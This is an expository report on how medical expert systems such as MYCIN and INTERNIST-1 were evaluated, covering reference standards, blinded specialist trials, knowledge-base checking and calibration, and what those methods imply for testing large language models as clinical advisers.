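# How medical expert systems were tested, and what that teaches about judging language models as clinicians

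## The systems and what it means to test one

Medical expert systems are computer programs that give advice about a patient by applying knowledge that people have written down as rules or as weighted links between findings and diseases. Researchers began building them in the early 1970s and soon had to work out how to show that the advice was good. Large language models (LLMs), which are trained on very large amounts of text and answer in ordinary language, now do much of the same work. Doctors ask them for possible diagnoses, and patients ask them whether to go to hospital. People who test LLMs for these uses face many of the same problems as the builders of expert systems.

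The idea of computer diagnosis is older than either kind of program. In 1959 Robert Ledley and Lee Lusted's "Reasoning Foundations of Medical Diagnosis", published in *Science*, set out a mathematical model for inferring a disease from a patient's findings. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, credit Ledley and Lusted with arguing that such programs should be judged on difficult patient cases, a standard that has held ever since. The best-known source of such cases is the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s case conference, in which an expert reasons aloud to a diagnosis before the journal reveals what the pathologist found.

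### The programs

A group at Stanford University started work in 1972 on MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on serious infections, at first of the blood and later meningitis. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments*, the opening chapter of the book Bruce Buchanan and Edward Shortliffe edited on the project, divides the program into two main parts. The knowledge base stores rules of the form "if A and B, then there is evidence for C", and the inference engine applies them to a patient. The engine starts from a goal, such as finding the likely organism, looks for rules that could settle it, and prompts the doctor for any missing facts those rules need. The doctor types short answers and gets back a list of organisms to treat for, with drugs and doses. MYCIN had about 500 rules, and physicians never used it routinely, according to the history of the field in *Enhancing Academic Advisement with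 Case-Based Reasoning* (2026).

Harry Pople, a computer scientist, and Jack Myers, a physician, built INTERNIST-1 at the University of Pittsburgh during the 1970s to diagnose diseases across internal medicine. *INTERNIST-1, An Experimental Computer-Based Diagnostic Consultant for General Internal Medicine* (Miller, Pople and Myers, 1982) reported its first systematic evaluation. By then, the knowledge base had taken 15 person-years of work and held profiles of more than 500 diseases, drawn from some 3,550 possible symptoms, history details, physical signs and laboratory results, together called findings. *Internist-I transcript* (Pople, 1982) shows that the program began a session by requesting findings, and the user entered as many as he chose. The program matched them against the profiles, asked for more when it needed to distinguish between closely matched diseases, and returned a differential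 diagnosis, a ranked list of diseases that could explain the patient's condition. Its successor, Quick Medical Reference (QMR), used the same knowledge base, and a company sold it from about 1989 until the early 2000s.

DXplain is the one system of that generation that hospitals and medical schools still subscribe to. Work on it began at Massachusetts General Hospital in the mid-1980s, and its coverage, meaning the set of diseases it is built to handle, has grown to about 2,700. Like QMR, it returns a ranked list. With both programs, whoever entered a case had to translate it into the developer's own vocabulary, as the testers did in *Performance of four computer based diagnostic systems*, so a score for either system partly reflects how well that person did the translation.

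The Leeds abdominal-pain program, AAPHelp, used data on real patients instead of hand-written rules, so it is not strictly an expert system. The surgeon Tim de Dombal and his colleagues, who reported on it in 1972, collected the data and applied Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability when new evidence comes in. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that 30 of every 100 people who arrive with sudden abdominal pain have appendicitis, and that tenderness low on the right side is present in 80% of those 30 and in 20% of the other 70. Then 24 people with appendicitis and 14 people without it have the tenderness, so the probability that a patient with the tenderness has appendicitis is 24 in 38, or 63%. Each further finding changes the probability in the same way. This report discusses AAPHelp alongside MYCIN because its makers tested it in working hospitals.

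Symptom-checker apps brought the same sort of tool to the public, mostly in the 2010s. A person answers a series of questions about their symptoms on a phone or website and receives a few possible causes, usually with advice on triage (how urgently they need care). The user has no medical training and has not done a physical examination.

LLMs reached a mass audience with ChatGPT in November 2022. They accept almost any text, from a sentence by a worried person to pages of hospital notes, and they can produce a differential diagnosis, a treatment plan or a letter to the patient. They have no list of diseases or rules that a doctor could print out and read. OpenAI's o1-preview, which Brodeur and colleagues used in most of their experiments, dates from September 2024, and newer models have since replaced it.

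### One patient, two kinds of answer

In January 1977 a 34-year-old man at Stanford developed meningitis. He had serious burns and a low white blood cell count, he was already on an antibiotic, and the laboratory saw no bacteria in the stained sample of his spinal fluid. *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation* preserves the program's whole session on his case, 43 numbered questions long, though his doctors did not use MYCIN to choose his treatment. One of the rules that fired was number 545. In plain words:

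> If the patient has bacterial meningitis, the stained spinal fluid shows no organisms, the patient has not had neurosurgery and is more than ten days old, and the infection began in hospital, then there is evidence for *E. coli* (0.75), *Klebsiella* (0.5) and *Staphylococcus* (0.3), among others.

The figures are certainty factors, which run from −1 to +1 and express how strongly the expert who wrote the rule thought the facts supported the conclusion. Rule 578 then added support (0.5) for *Pseudomonas* because of the burns. At the end, MYCIN listed four bacteria that treatment should cover and recommended ampicillin and gentamicin together, with a dose for each based on the man's weight and a warning against mixing the two in one bottle.

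An LLM given the same facts might write something like this, which is an invented example and not the output of any model:

> This is most likely hospital-acquired bacterial meningitis. His burns and low white count make *Pseudomonas* and similar bacteria a real concern, and I would not rule out *Staphylococcus*. I'd start meropenem and vancomycin now rather than wait for the cultures, and ask an infectious disease specialist to see him today. Has anyone checked his kidney function?

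An examiner can trace MYCIN's mention of *E. coli* to numbered rules with a doctor's name on them. The second answer has no such rules behind it, and asking again may produce different wording or a different drug. It is also harder to score, because someone has to decide whether the missing doses are a fault, whether the closing question earns credit, and how to treat a recommendation for meropenem, which doctors did not have in 1977.

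### What counts as the right answer

Any score needs a reference standard, the answer that counts as correct. The MYCIN team distinguished two kinds in *The Problem of Evaluation*. One is what eventually turns out to be true of the patient, such as the bacterium that grows in the laboratory or the tumour seen under the microscope. The other is what human experts say when given the same information as the program.

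The MYCIN team counted the program as correct when it agreed with the experts, even if the experts turned out to be mistaken. They chose not to judge it against what the laboratory eventually found, and they explained why with a hypothetical case. The program recommends drugs to cover four likely bacteria, and the laboratory then grows a fifth, a rare one that none of the experts on the case had expected. The program had still given the advice that a good specialist would have given that day, and the doctor had to choose a drug before the culture result came back. The patient's outcome was no better as a standard, because some people die of overwhelming infections under the best available treatment, and occasionally someone recovers on the wrong antibiotic.

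If experts set the standard, a program that is better than they are loses marks whenever it disagrees with them. The standard is also inconsistent when experts disagree with each other, as they often do in infectious disease. A later finding, such as a pathology report, avoids both problems, but it can usually establish only which disease a patient had, not which treatment was wisest.

The evaluation of INTERNIST-1 instead used case conferences, for which the journal prints the final diagnosis. Modern studies often use both standards. Brodeur and colleagues scored o1-preview's differential diagnoses against the published answers to 143 case conferences. They scored its treatment decisions on five vignettes, which are short written descriptions of patients, against a list of points that 25 physicians had helped develop. Scoring against the published answers still required judgement. Two doctors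 rated how close each list of diagnoses came to the true one, and they gave the same rating in 120 of the 143 cases.

### Fair scoring

Judges may mark an answer differently if they know it came from a machine. In MYCIN's second evaluation, the experts saw the patients' charts and the program's advice, and they knew the advice came from a program. One complained that the computer lacked "an adequate sense of how sick this patient is", which is a view about computers as much as about the treatment. To prevent this bias, the team blinded the judges in the third evaluation, so they didn't know which answers were the machine's. Blinding is harder with LLMs because judges may recognize their prose, so careful researchers check whether it worked. When Brodeur and colleagues asked their two blinded judges to guess the source of each differential diagnosis, one answered "can't tell" 84% of the time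 and the other 94%.

A score also needs a comparator, meaning people or systems that do the same task and are scored the same way. The MYCIN team had wanted 90% approval from experts before anyone used the program on patients. They reconsidered when outside experts, marking blind, gave Stanford faculty specialists 70 to 80% at best. Without that comparison, MYCIN's score of about 75% in earlier evaluations had looked like a failure. According to Brodeur and colleagues, most studies of LLMs in diagnosis and treatment have not compared them with doctors. They think this was excusable for earlier programs, whose poor performance was obvious without a doctor's score.

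Contamination, the presence of test cases or their answers in the material that a system was built or trained on, can spoil a test unnoticed. Builders of expert systems risked it by refining their programs on case after case. By 1973 the MYCIN group had run perhaps a hundred cases through the program, changing the rules whenever one went badly, and a good score on those hundred would have proved little. Myers and his students did the same with INTERNIST-1, often using published case conferences, so for the formal evaluation Miller and colleagues chose conferences that the program had never analysed. These builders knew which cases they had used, but the developers of an LLM gather so much text that it may include a journal's cases and their answers, and an outside tester usually cannot check. Testers must rely on indirect methods, and Brodeur and colleagues used both of those available, comparing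 scores on cases published before and after the training text was collected and using cases that had never been in print.

### Accuracy and benefit

A program can pass all of this and still do patients no good. Accurate answers benefit patients only if patients fare better because someone had them. The doctor may have already reached the same diagnosis, or may not believe the program. A patient may leave out the one symptom that mattered. A program can also improve one kind of accuracy just by listing more possible diseases, because a longer list is more likely to include the right one. Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits (1987), in *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, observed that lists generated from INTERNIST's data were usually quite long and did little to narrow the search, though they could serve as a checklist.

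The MYCIN team's *The Problem of Evaluation* lists nine steps in the development of an expert system, and a structured test of its advice is only the fourth. The fifth tests whether the intended users will accept the program. Later steps include a long trial in one working setting and studies of what changes when many people use the program, with measurements before and after. Testing the advice first makes a later rejection easier to explain. If doctors refuse a program whose advice has been shown to be sound, the fault must lie elsewhere, perhaps in the wording of its questions or the time it takes. In the early 1980s, few systems had reached the fourth step, and essentially none had been formally tested at the fifth. A few years later, Schwartz and colleagues found few programs, if any, with an active role as consultants to physicians.

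Some testers have said clearly which step they were on. Miller and colleagues wrote that their trial was not meant to validate INTERNIST-1 for clinical use, and that nobody should use case conferences to do so. The same distinction came up in 2026, when a press release announced that an LLM had outperformed doctors in emergency room decisions. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey described the study as excellent but called the release's opening line too optimistic, because the model had offered second opinions on diagnosis and had not managed any patients.

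People now ask LLMs medical questions that no one asked MYCIN, and developers release new models faster than most clinical trials can finish. Which of the safeguards that expert-system builders developed still protect tests of these models, which have testers dropped, and what others were missing from the start?

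## Inspecting what a system knows

Testers could learn a lot about an expert system before running any cases, because people had written down all its knowledge. They could print a disease's profile and ask a specialist whether it was right, or search the rules for contradictions. When the program gave a bad answer, they could look for the entry that had caused it. Nobody can read an LLM this way, so testers have to infer its knowledge from its answers.

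### A disease profile and its weights

Each of INTERNIST-1's 500-odd disease profiles listed findings with two numbers for each. The evoking strength, from 0 to 5, was how strongly the finding should make a doctor think of that disease. The frequency, from 1 to 5, was an estimate of how often patients with the disease have the finding. Each finding also had an import, which was the same for every disease and ran from 1, for something healthy people often have, to 5, for something the final diagnosis must explain. Miller and colleagues described the numbers as shorthand for judgement, since the medical literature seldom gave true figures.

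The profile of alcoholic hepatitis, a liver inflammation that heavy drinking causes, has 75 findings, and anyone who knows the disease can check them line by line. A reader can spot, for example, that the printed list includes both jaundice and lowered blood bilirubin, even though jaundice comes from raised bilirubin. This may be a printing error.

To score a disease, the program added points for each of the patient's findings that the disease could explain: 1, 4, 10, 20, 40 or 80 points for evoking strengths of 0 to 5. It took points off for findings that the disease often produces but that the patient did not have (1, 4, 7, 15 or 30, depending on the frequency). It also took points off for findings that the disease left unexplained (2, 6, 10, 20 or 40, depending on the import). Suppose a patient has jaundice, a history of alcoholism, no fever, and a liver biopsy with Mallory bodies, which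 are clumps of damaged protein inside the cells. The patient also has one finding of import 3 that alcoholic hepatitis does not explain. The score for alcoholic hepatitis is then:

| Finding | Number in the knowledge base | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Jaundice | evoking strength 1 | +4 |
| Chronic alcoholism | evoking strength 2 | +10 |
| Mallory bodies on biopsy | evoking strength 3 | +20 |
| No fever | frequency 4 | −15 |
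| Unexplained finding | import 3 | −10 |
| Total | | 9 |

A doctor who thought 15 points was too large a penalty for the absence of fever could trace the penalty to a single entry and dispute that entry. It was a 4, which means that a substantial majority of patients with the disease have a fever.

The program used the total only to compare diseases. Two diseases were competitors if together they explained no more of the patient's findings than one of them did alone. The program chose the leading disease when it was at least 90 points ahead of its nearest competitor, slightly more than the 80 points given for a finding that indicates only one disease. Otherwise it asked more questions, and if it ran out of useful ones, it printed the candidates in order without choosing one.

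### Tracing an error to its source

When Miller and colleagues tried the program on published hospital cases, they sorted its errors into eight types, four in the knowledge base and four in the program that used it. The greatest failing, with six instances, was attributing a finding to the wrong cause. In one case the program diagnosed hepatic encephalopathy, a brain disturbance caused by liver disease, and attributed the patient's low blood potassium to it. Low potassium can help trigger encephalopathy but does not result from it, so the program should have looked for a separate cause.

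Miller and colleagues could identify exactly what had gone wrong. The disease profiles mixed factors that predispose someone to a disease with findings that the disease produces. Once the program had made a diagnosis, it dropped every finding on that disease's profile from further scoring, and it could not retract the diagnosis when contrary evidence turned up.

They traced other errors just as precisely. The program diagnosed a liver tumour in a patient who had pancreatitis because it could not represent which organ was pressing on the stomach. Two failures arose because it did not recognize severity. The remaining types included omissions and mistakes in the profiles, faults in the scoring, failure to account for the order of events, and failure to consider a complicated illness as a whole.

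Finding the cause of an error did not always make it easy to fix. Editing one line could add a missing finding or correct a wrong number, but the potassium error required a new kind of profile, built around intermediate states of the body. A disease could then explain a finding only if the patient had the state that produces it. The same change would have stopped the program from counting related findings twice. For example, people with raised conjugated bilirubin in the blood usually have bilirubin in the urine too, but the program gave full points for each finding, which unfairly favored the most common explanation for the pair.

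### Checking the rules against one another

Those errors were found only because someone had run a case. In *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System* (1982), Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe described a program that looked for faults in a knowledge base without using patient cases. They built it for ONCOCIN, an expert system that advised doctors at Stanford's cancer clinic on patients in trials of experimental treatments. The program is generally thought to be the first tool of its kind, according to Preece's *Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems*.

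The checker gathered all the rules that set the same quantity in the same setting, such as the dose of Cytoxan within a drug combination called CVP. The Cytoxan rules depended on three yes-or-no conditions: whether the patient's blood counts called for a reduced dose, whether this was the first cycle of chemotherapy, and whether it was the first cycle after significant radiation. The checker listed all eight combinations of these conditions in a table, with the dose that each rule would set.

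In this table, the checker found two rules that applied to the same patients but set different doses, which is a conflict. Another two rules applied to the same patients and set the same dose, so one was redundant. Two of the eight combinations had no rule. One of these was a patient in the first cycle with no recent radiation and blood counts that called for a reduced dose. The checker printed the missing rule in plain English and left the dose blank for the builders to fill in if the rule made sense. It also looked for subsumption, where two rules have the same conclusion but one has extra conditions, so the broader rule applies whenever the narrower one does.

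A person still had to judge what the checking programs reported. A program that expects a rule for every combination of patient attributes will report missing rules for pregnant men. Preece calls such entries anomalies, meaning that they are suspicious but sometimes harmless or deliberate. Whether they do harm also depends on the system. In ONCOCIN, the first rule to succeed set the dose, so a duplicate rule did no harm until someone changed one copy and not the other. MYCIN added up evidence from several rules, so a duplicate would have counted the same evidence twice.

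While the team was building ONCOCIN, the checker found rules that their cancer specialist had overlooked, as well as conflicts, mostly where someone had assigned a rule to the wrong treatment. Later tools found faults in industrial expert systems already in use. But these checks only compare rules with one another, so they would have found no fault if a specialist had got every dose wrong in a consistent way. *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of the MYCIN book, concluded that reading and checking the rules was not enough where knowledge consists of rules of thumb, and that running cases was the best test.

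### Changing the numbers and rerunning old cases

MYCIN's certainty factors were a different worry. Experts had estimated most of them, and one of Stanford's infectious disease professors warned the team that East Coast specialists would probably disagree with Stanford's figures. If small changes to the numbers altered the recommended treatment, the program's advice would depend on guesswork.

*Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, another chapter of the MYCIN book, describes a 1979 experiment in which Bill Clancey and Greg Cooper measured how much the numbers mattered. They reran the ten meningitis cases from the program's third evaluation with every certainty factor rounded to a coarser scale. The original scale had 1,000 steps between 0 and 1, while the coarsest had two, leaving only 0, 0.5 and 1. Rounding to that scale would raise the 0.3 that rule 545 gave to *Staphylococcus* to 0.5,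 the same value as *Klebsiella*.

| Steps between 0 and 1 | Cases with nothing changed | Cases with new organisms but the same treatment | Cases with new organisms and a new treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 6 | 3 |

Even on the coarsest scale, MYCIN would have recommended the same treatment for seven of the ten patients. Its chains of rules were short, and often only one rule bore on a conclusion, so rounding errors had little chance to build up. It also helped that one drug works against many kinds of bacteria, but a program that had to name a single disease would not have that advantage. The team concluded that the content of the rules mattered more than the numbers on them, and that experts need not agonize over whether to give a link 0.7 or 0.8.

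MYCIN treated a conclusion with a certainty of 0.2 or less as unknown. Clancey warned in 1976 that when several weak rules added up to a total near that cutoff, a slight adjustment to one of them could change whether further rules applied.

Adding a rule could also make the program fail on cases it had previously handled well. To catch this, *The Problem of Evaluation* recommends keeping a library of old cases on the computer and rerunning them after each change. EMYCIN, a tool for building expert systems that was made by removing the medical knowledge from MYCIN, could compare the new conclusions with stored correct ones and print an explanation of why it had reached the wrong conclusions and missed the right ones. But Suwa and colleagues thought that even hundreds of test runs could rarely guarantee that the rules were free of errors.

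### Where coverage ends

A tester can also find out what a written knowledge base leaves out. MYCIN had a list of 120 organisms, and its rules linked 25 of them directly to evidence. INTERNIST-1 covered an estimated 70 to 75% of the major diagnoses in internal medicine. Its chance of covering every diagnosis in a case was lower, because seriously ill patients often have several diseases at once. If a patient has three major diagnoses and each has a 75% chance of being in the knowledge base, the chance that all three are is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or 42%. Miller and colleagues could look up which diagnoses were missing and leave cases with those diagnoses out of their trial.

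The people who built expert systems knew the programs' limits, but the programs had no reliable way to detect a patient who fell outside them. If a patient's disease is missing from INTERNIST-1's knowledge base, the program cannot name it, but it scores all the others as usual and settles on the leader if the nearest competitor is 90 points behind. The leader's score can be very low. The 9 points for alcoholic hepatitis would be enough if the next competitor had −81, or if there was no competitor. A doctor might become suspicious if the program left the choice open or if important findings remained unexplained, but both also happened with diseases the program covered.

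MYCIN could also accept impossible information. The computer scientist John McCarthy mischievously told it that a sample had come from the amniotic fluid of a male patient, and it accepted the answer. It had a rule that male patients are not pregnant, but nothing connected that rule to the source of the sample. *Major Lessons from This Work* says the team knew of no safeguard against malicious or ignorant users.

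Some older programs checked what people typed. *Comparing the Performances of a 54-Year-Old Computer-Based Consultation to ChatGPT-4o* (2025) gave the same case of metabolic acidosis, an excess of acid in the blood, to GPT-4o and to a program William Schwartz published in 1970. The old program identified the acidosis and flagged implausible values. GPT-4o's analysis was much fuller, but it occasionally went beyond the information provided. This was only one case, and checking whether a laboratory value is plausible is far easier than detecting a disease that nobody has entered.

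### Abstention and confidence in language models

An LLM has no list of diseases, so people have to set its limits from outside. Investigators can exclude some kinds of patient from a study, as they did when testing AMIE, Google's conversational medical system, in a clinic. Developers can warn against certain uses. These limits protect people only if someone enforces them, because a model may answer an excluded patient as readily as any other. They also reflect where people are willing to use the model, which may include many cases it doesn't know enough to handle. *A roadmap for medical large language models* cautions that better scores on general tests do not necessarily make a model safe with ambiguous cases or with cases unlike those in its training.

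Researchers have therefore tested whether models hold back when they should. In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams and from AMBOSS, a private collection of clinical questions, in their original form and in three altered versions. The first version added an option to decline to answer. For the second, the researchers removed details that GPT-4.1-mini had identified as essential to the answer. The third combined both changes.

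They recorded how often each model declined and measured its uncertainty with conformal prediction, which turns a model's probabilities into a shortlist that should include the correct answer at least 90% of the time. A longer shortlist means the model is less certain. They used 30% of the questions to set the cut-off, the minimum probability an option needed to make the shortlist. For example, if the cut-off were 0.2 and a model gave four options probabilities of 0.55, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05, the shortlist would contain the first two.

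Even highly accurate models often failed to decline when they were uncertain. Adding an option to decline generally raised both their uncertainty and how often they declined, far more than removing essential facts did. A doctor should do the opposite and hesitate over a missing test result, whether or not the form has a box for "don't know". Part of the difference may come from the design, since an extra option adds a possible entry to the shortlist, and some questions may have remained answerable after the deletions. Larger models, worked examples in the prompt and instructions to reason step by step helped little.

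The technique also needs the probabilities behind each answer. OpenAI does not release these for its reasoning models, so Machcha and colleagues had to leave those models out when they tested the effect of reasoning. Outside testers of such models have to rely on their written output, including any stated confidence.

Griot and colleagues argued in *Nature Communications* in 2025 that LLMs lack the metacognition (awareness of what one does and does not know) needed for reliable medical reasoning. *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026) put the 1,373 questions of MetaMedQA, the test behind that argument, to two OpenAI models. Each model had to give an answer, state its confidence as a number and judge whether it needed more information.

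| | gpt-4.1-nano | gpt-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 56.4% | 84.9% |
| Average stated confidence | 79.7% | 91.2% |
| Calibration error | 0.276 | 0.062 |
| Brier score | 0.318 | 0.112 |
| Ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones | 0.582 | 0.819 |
| Recognized that the correct option was missing | 19.1% | 67.8% |
| Recognized that the question was unanswerable | 25.9% | 56.2% |

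A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. The calibration error is the average gap between the stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. gpt-4.1-nano scored 0.318, which is worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by stating 50% confidence in every answer.

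The newer model's score of 0.112 is much better, but most of the improvement comes from being right more often. Assigning every answer a confidence of 84.9%, the share of questions gpt-5.5 answers correctly, would score 0.128. The model's stated confidence was still informative. It was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one in about 82% of such pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

These results no longer fit the blanket claim that LLMs lack metacognition, though gpt-4.1-nano is a small, cheap model, so the comparison exaggerates a year's progress. The newer model still failed in ways that would matter in a clinic. It missed about a third of the questions whose correct option was absent and over two-fifths of the unanswerable ones, and its average confidence was high even when it was wrong.

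Neither set of questions shows where a model's medical knowledge runs out. A careful reader could notice the flaw in an unanswerable question, but a patient's case gives no similar clue that the disease barely appears in the model's training text. Testers who cannot search that text do not know which diseases to test.

### Whether the explanation matches the answer

When MYCIN asked for a fact, the doctor could type WHY to see the rule that required it. Typing HOW displayed the rules behind a conclusion. Both replies came from a record of the rules the program had used, so the explanation could not differ from the reasoning. But the explanations were not always enlightening. According to *Major Lessons from This Work*, the rules left out many of the causes that linked a finding to a conclusion and did not separate the key conditions from those that set the context. When the team used the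 rules in GUIDON, a program for teaching students, they found that the knowledge base was good enough for giving advice but not for teaching.

An LLM can explain itself far more fluently than an expert system can, but it produces the explanation in the same way as the answer, and the two need not have the same basis. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it gives the real grounds for the answer. Testers can check for this by changing the case. If a model attributes its diagnosis of a blood clot in the lung to the patient's recent long flight, the tester can delete the flight and ask again. If the model still diagnoses a clot with the same confidence, the flight probably mattered less than the explanation suggested. A tester can also add a remark that a senior colleague suspects a clot. If that changes the diagnosis, a faithful explanation should mention the colleague. Faithfulness also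 matters legally, because American rules on medical software depend partly on whether a doctor can review the basis for its advice.

In *Critique of impure reason*, Sim and Chen (2025) found surprisingly little research on how medical LLMs reason, compared with research on how accurately they predict. Much of the existing work judges the quality of the models' stated reasoning. *Automating expert-level medical reasoning evaluation of large language models* warns that a model may reach the right diagnosis without citing evidence from clinical guidelines or considering a full range of alternatives. *Entity-centric evaluation of large language model responses for medical question-answering tasks* argues that testers should check whether an answer accounts for the patient's details, such as how long a symptom has lasted, because a small detail can change the diagnosis.

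These checks can expose careless or unsupported advice, but they cannot establish faithfulness, because a model could write an excellent justification for an answer it reached in some other way.

### Fixed versions and reruns

Miller and colleagues did not change INTERNIST-1's knowledge base during their trial. Researchers testing an LLM can similarly use one fixed version throughout and report its exact name. A study that names only "ChatGPT" could have used any of several models, so nobody can repeat it properly. Even if a study names the exact version, nobody can repeat it once the developer withdraws that version.

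Rerunning old cases is, if anything, easier than it was in the 1970s. *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* put an existing set of questions to a newer model, and a hospital could do the same with its own cases whenever a supplier updates its software. But the results are harder to act on. When EMYCIN got an old case wrong, it printed an explanation of the error, and the builders could go to the rules concerned. When an LLM's score drops after an update, the tester can see which cases it now gets wrong but has no rule to look up. An LLM's answers also vary between runs, so the tester has to put each case to both versions several times to tell a real decline from chance.

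## MYCIN's advice judged blind by specialists

MYCIN's builders asked infectious disease specialists to grade its advice, because they could not tell by reading its rules whether the advice was good enough for a patient. They ran three trials during the 1970s, each designed to fix faults they had found in the previous one. In the third, eight specialists graded prescriptions from MYCIN and from people without knowing that any came from a computer.

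### Two trials with judges who knew

Edward Shortliffe ran the first trial for his 1974 doctoral dissertation. Five faculty members and fellows (doctors completing their specialist training) in Stanford's infectious disease division reviewed MYCIN's advice on 15 patients with bacteremia (bacteria in the blood). Each judge ran the program in person for the first patient, then read printouts of the other 14 sessions. At several points, the judges had to say whether MYCIN was right to treat the patient, whether it had correctly identified the organisms that mattered, and whether the drugs it recommended covered them. MYCIN's approval rating was just under 75%.

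In *The Problem of Evaluation*, the MYCIN team described what had gone wrong. The judges complained that a printout gave them no feel for the patient, and they wondered how the program could manage without one. They seemed to hold the program to a stricter standard than they would a human consultant. All the judges worked where the team had built MYCIN, and critics pointed out that prescribing habits and drug resistance vary by region. Some judges were reluctant to spend the time the work required. Nobody knew what rating a human specialist would have received.

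The next trial, which began in January 1976, addressed some of these problems. Five of the ten judges came from other medical centres, and the team paid all ten a small fee. According to *Biomedical Knowledge Engineering and Infectious Diseases* (Cohen, 1977), the project's application for further funding, the team took consecutive patients with positive blood cultures, with a few exclusions, until they had 15, including at least ten for whom MYCIN recommended treatment. The team now gave the judges clinical notes on each patient as well as the printout, and the form instructed them to write down their own diagnosis and treatment before they reached MYCIN's.

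They still knew they were marking a program, and some took more than a year to return their booklets. The team had improved the rules considerably since the first trial, but the approval rating was again about 75%.

The abstract of the 1979 paper on this trial gives a much higher figure, 90.9%. Cohen's interim results, from the nine judges who had replied by then, explain the difference. MYCIN recommended drugs for 11 of the 15 patients, so the judges gave 99 ratings of its treatments, and 75% of these were favourable. The team also counted the patients for whom most of the judges approved of the treatment, which was 10 of the 11, or 90.9%. A treatment that seven of the nine judges approve scores 78% by the first method but counts as a complete success by the second.

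| What the judges rated | Favourable ratings | Patients with a favourable majority |
|---|---|---|
| Identity of the organisms | 75.6% | 9 of 11 |
| Choice of drugs | 75% | 10 of 11 |
| Overall performance ("good" or "excellent") | 59.3% | 9 of 15 |

The counting method matters because the team's 90% target was for the share of cases in which a majority of experts approved, while the 75% in Cohen's figures is a share of ratings. Counted by majorities, MYCIN's choice of drugs just passed, although with only 11 patients, a majority rejecting it in one more case would have lowered the result to 82%. But only one of the nine judges thought the program as a whole was already of considerable use as a clinical tool, and two thought it was of no use.

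When Cohen compared the judges' own prescriptions, he found that any two judges had chosen identical drugs only 35% of the time, so no program could have satisfied them all. He wrote that the ideal question was whether experts approved of MYCIN's choices at least as often as they approved of one another's. The trial could not answer that question. The team would have had to send every judge the other nine judges' prescriptions to mark, and the judges had already taken months over the first set.

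### The meningitis trial

The last trial was designed so that busy specialists could answer that question. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) tested the program's choice of drugs for meningitis before the laboratory had identified the cause.

A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods or its meningitis rules picked ten difficult cases from the records of a county hospital affiliated with Stanford. The ten had to include at least one case each of tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial meningitis, and no more than three viral cases. For each patient, the team wrote a detailed summary of the history, examination, laboratory results and time in hospital up to treatment. They then ran MYCIN, unchanged, on the summaries alone.

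Eight people at Stanford who had no connection with the project prescribed from the same summaries. They were five faculty specialists in infectious disease, a senior fellow, a resident (a doctor in general hospital training) and a medical student. The last two had just finished six weeks in infectious disease. All eight could consult textbooks and take as long as they liked. MYCIN's recommendation and the treatment the county hospital had actually given brought the total to ten prescriptions for each patient.

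The judges were eight specialists from other institutions who had published on the treatment of meningitis. They received each summary with its ten prescriptions in random order and in the same format. After writing down their own choice of treatment, they rated each prescription as equivalent to their choice, an acceptable alternative or not acceptable. With ten prescribers and ten patients, the eight judges gave 800 ratings. The team had cut the form down to a few essential questions, and the whole evaluation took less than half as long as the previous one.

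Hiding the source of the advice guarded against bias both for and against computers. The format helped keep the source hidden, because a standardized list of drugs and doses reveals little about who wrote it.

Including human prescribers in the trial guarded against other mistakes. The University of St Andrews' *Case Study*, a lecture slide that uses the trial to teach experimental design, points out that the student did badly, so the problems cannot have been easy. If the student had scored as well as the faculty, a high score for MYCIN would have meant very little, because either anyone could have treated these patients or the judges could not tell good prescribing from bad. *Case Study* also suggests checking that the standard is not too low, for example by confirming that random choices do worse. Yu and colleagues did not test random choices, so the student's score is the closest thing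 to a low baseline.

| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings (of 80) | Patients with a favourable majority (of 10) | Patients whose treatable infection the drugs missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty member 1 | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty member 2 | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty member 3 | 46 (57.5%) | 4 | 0 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
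| Faculty member 4 | 44 (55%) | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Faculty member 5 | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

The five faculty specialists averaged 55.5%, almost ten points below MYCIN. Three had published enough on meningitis to have qualified as judges.

MYCIN's treatment did not get majority approval from the judges for three patients, and in all three cases it was penicillin alone. For a patient with meningococcal meningitis, four judges had also chosen penicillin. The other four had added a second antibiotic, chloramphenicol, until the laboratory identified the organism, and they rated MYCIN's choice unacceptable. For infections with group B *Streptococcus* and with *Listeria*, most judges wanted two drugs. Penicillin would have worked against the actual organism in each case, but the judges who rejected it wanted to cover more possible organisms while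 the cause was still unknown.

The last column of the table uses the other kind of reference standard, what the patient turned out to have. Five of the seven misses involved one patient with tuberculous meningitis, who was prescribed either drugs that do not work against tuberculosis or no drugs at all. Only five prescribers missed anything, so all five must have missed this patient, and the student must have made the other two misses. For everyone else, whether the column shows 0 or 1 depends only on this patient. A subtle clue was that the headache and other neurological symptoms had lasted a week before the patient came to hospital. Yu and colleagues attributed MYCIN's success partly to the way it systematically checked the risk factors for each type of meningitis and could not leave out a rare disease.

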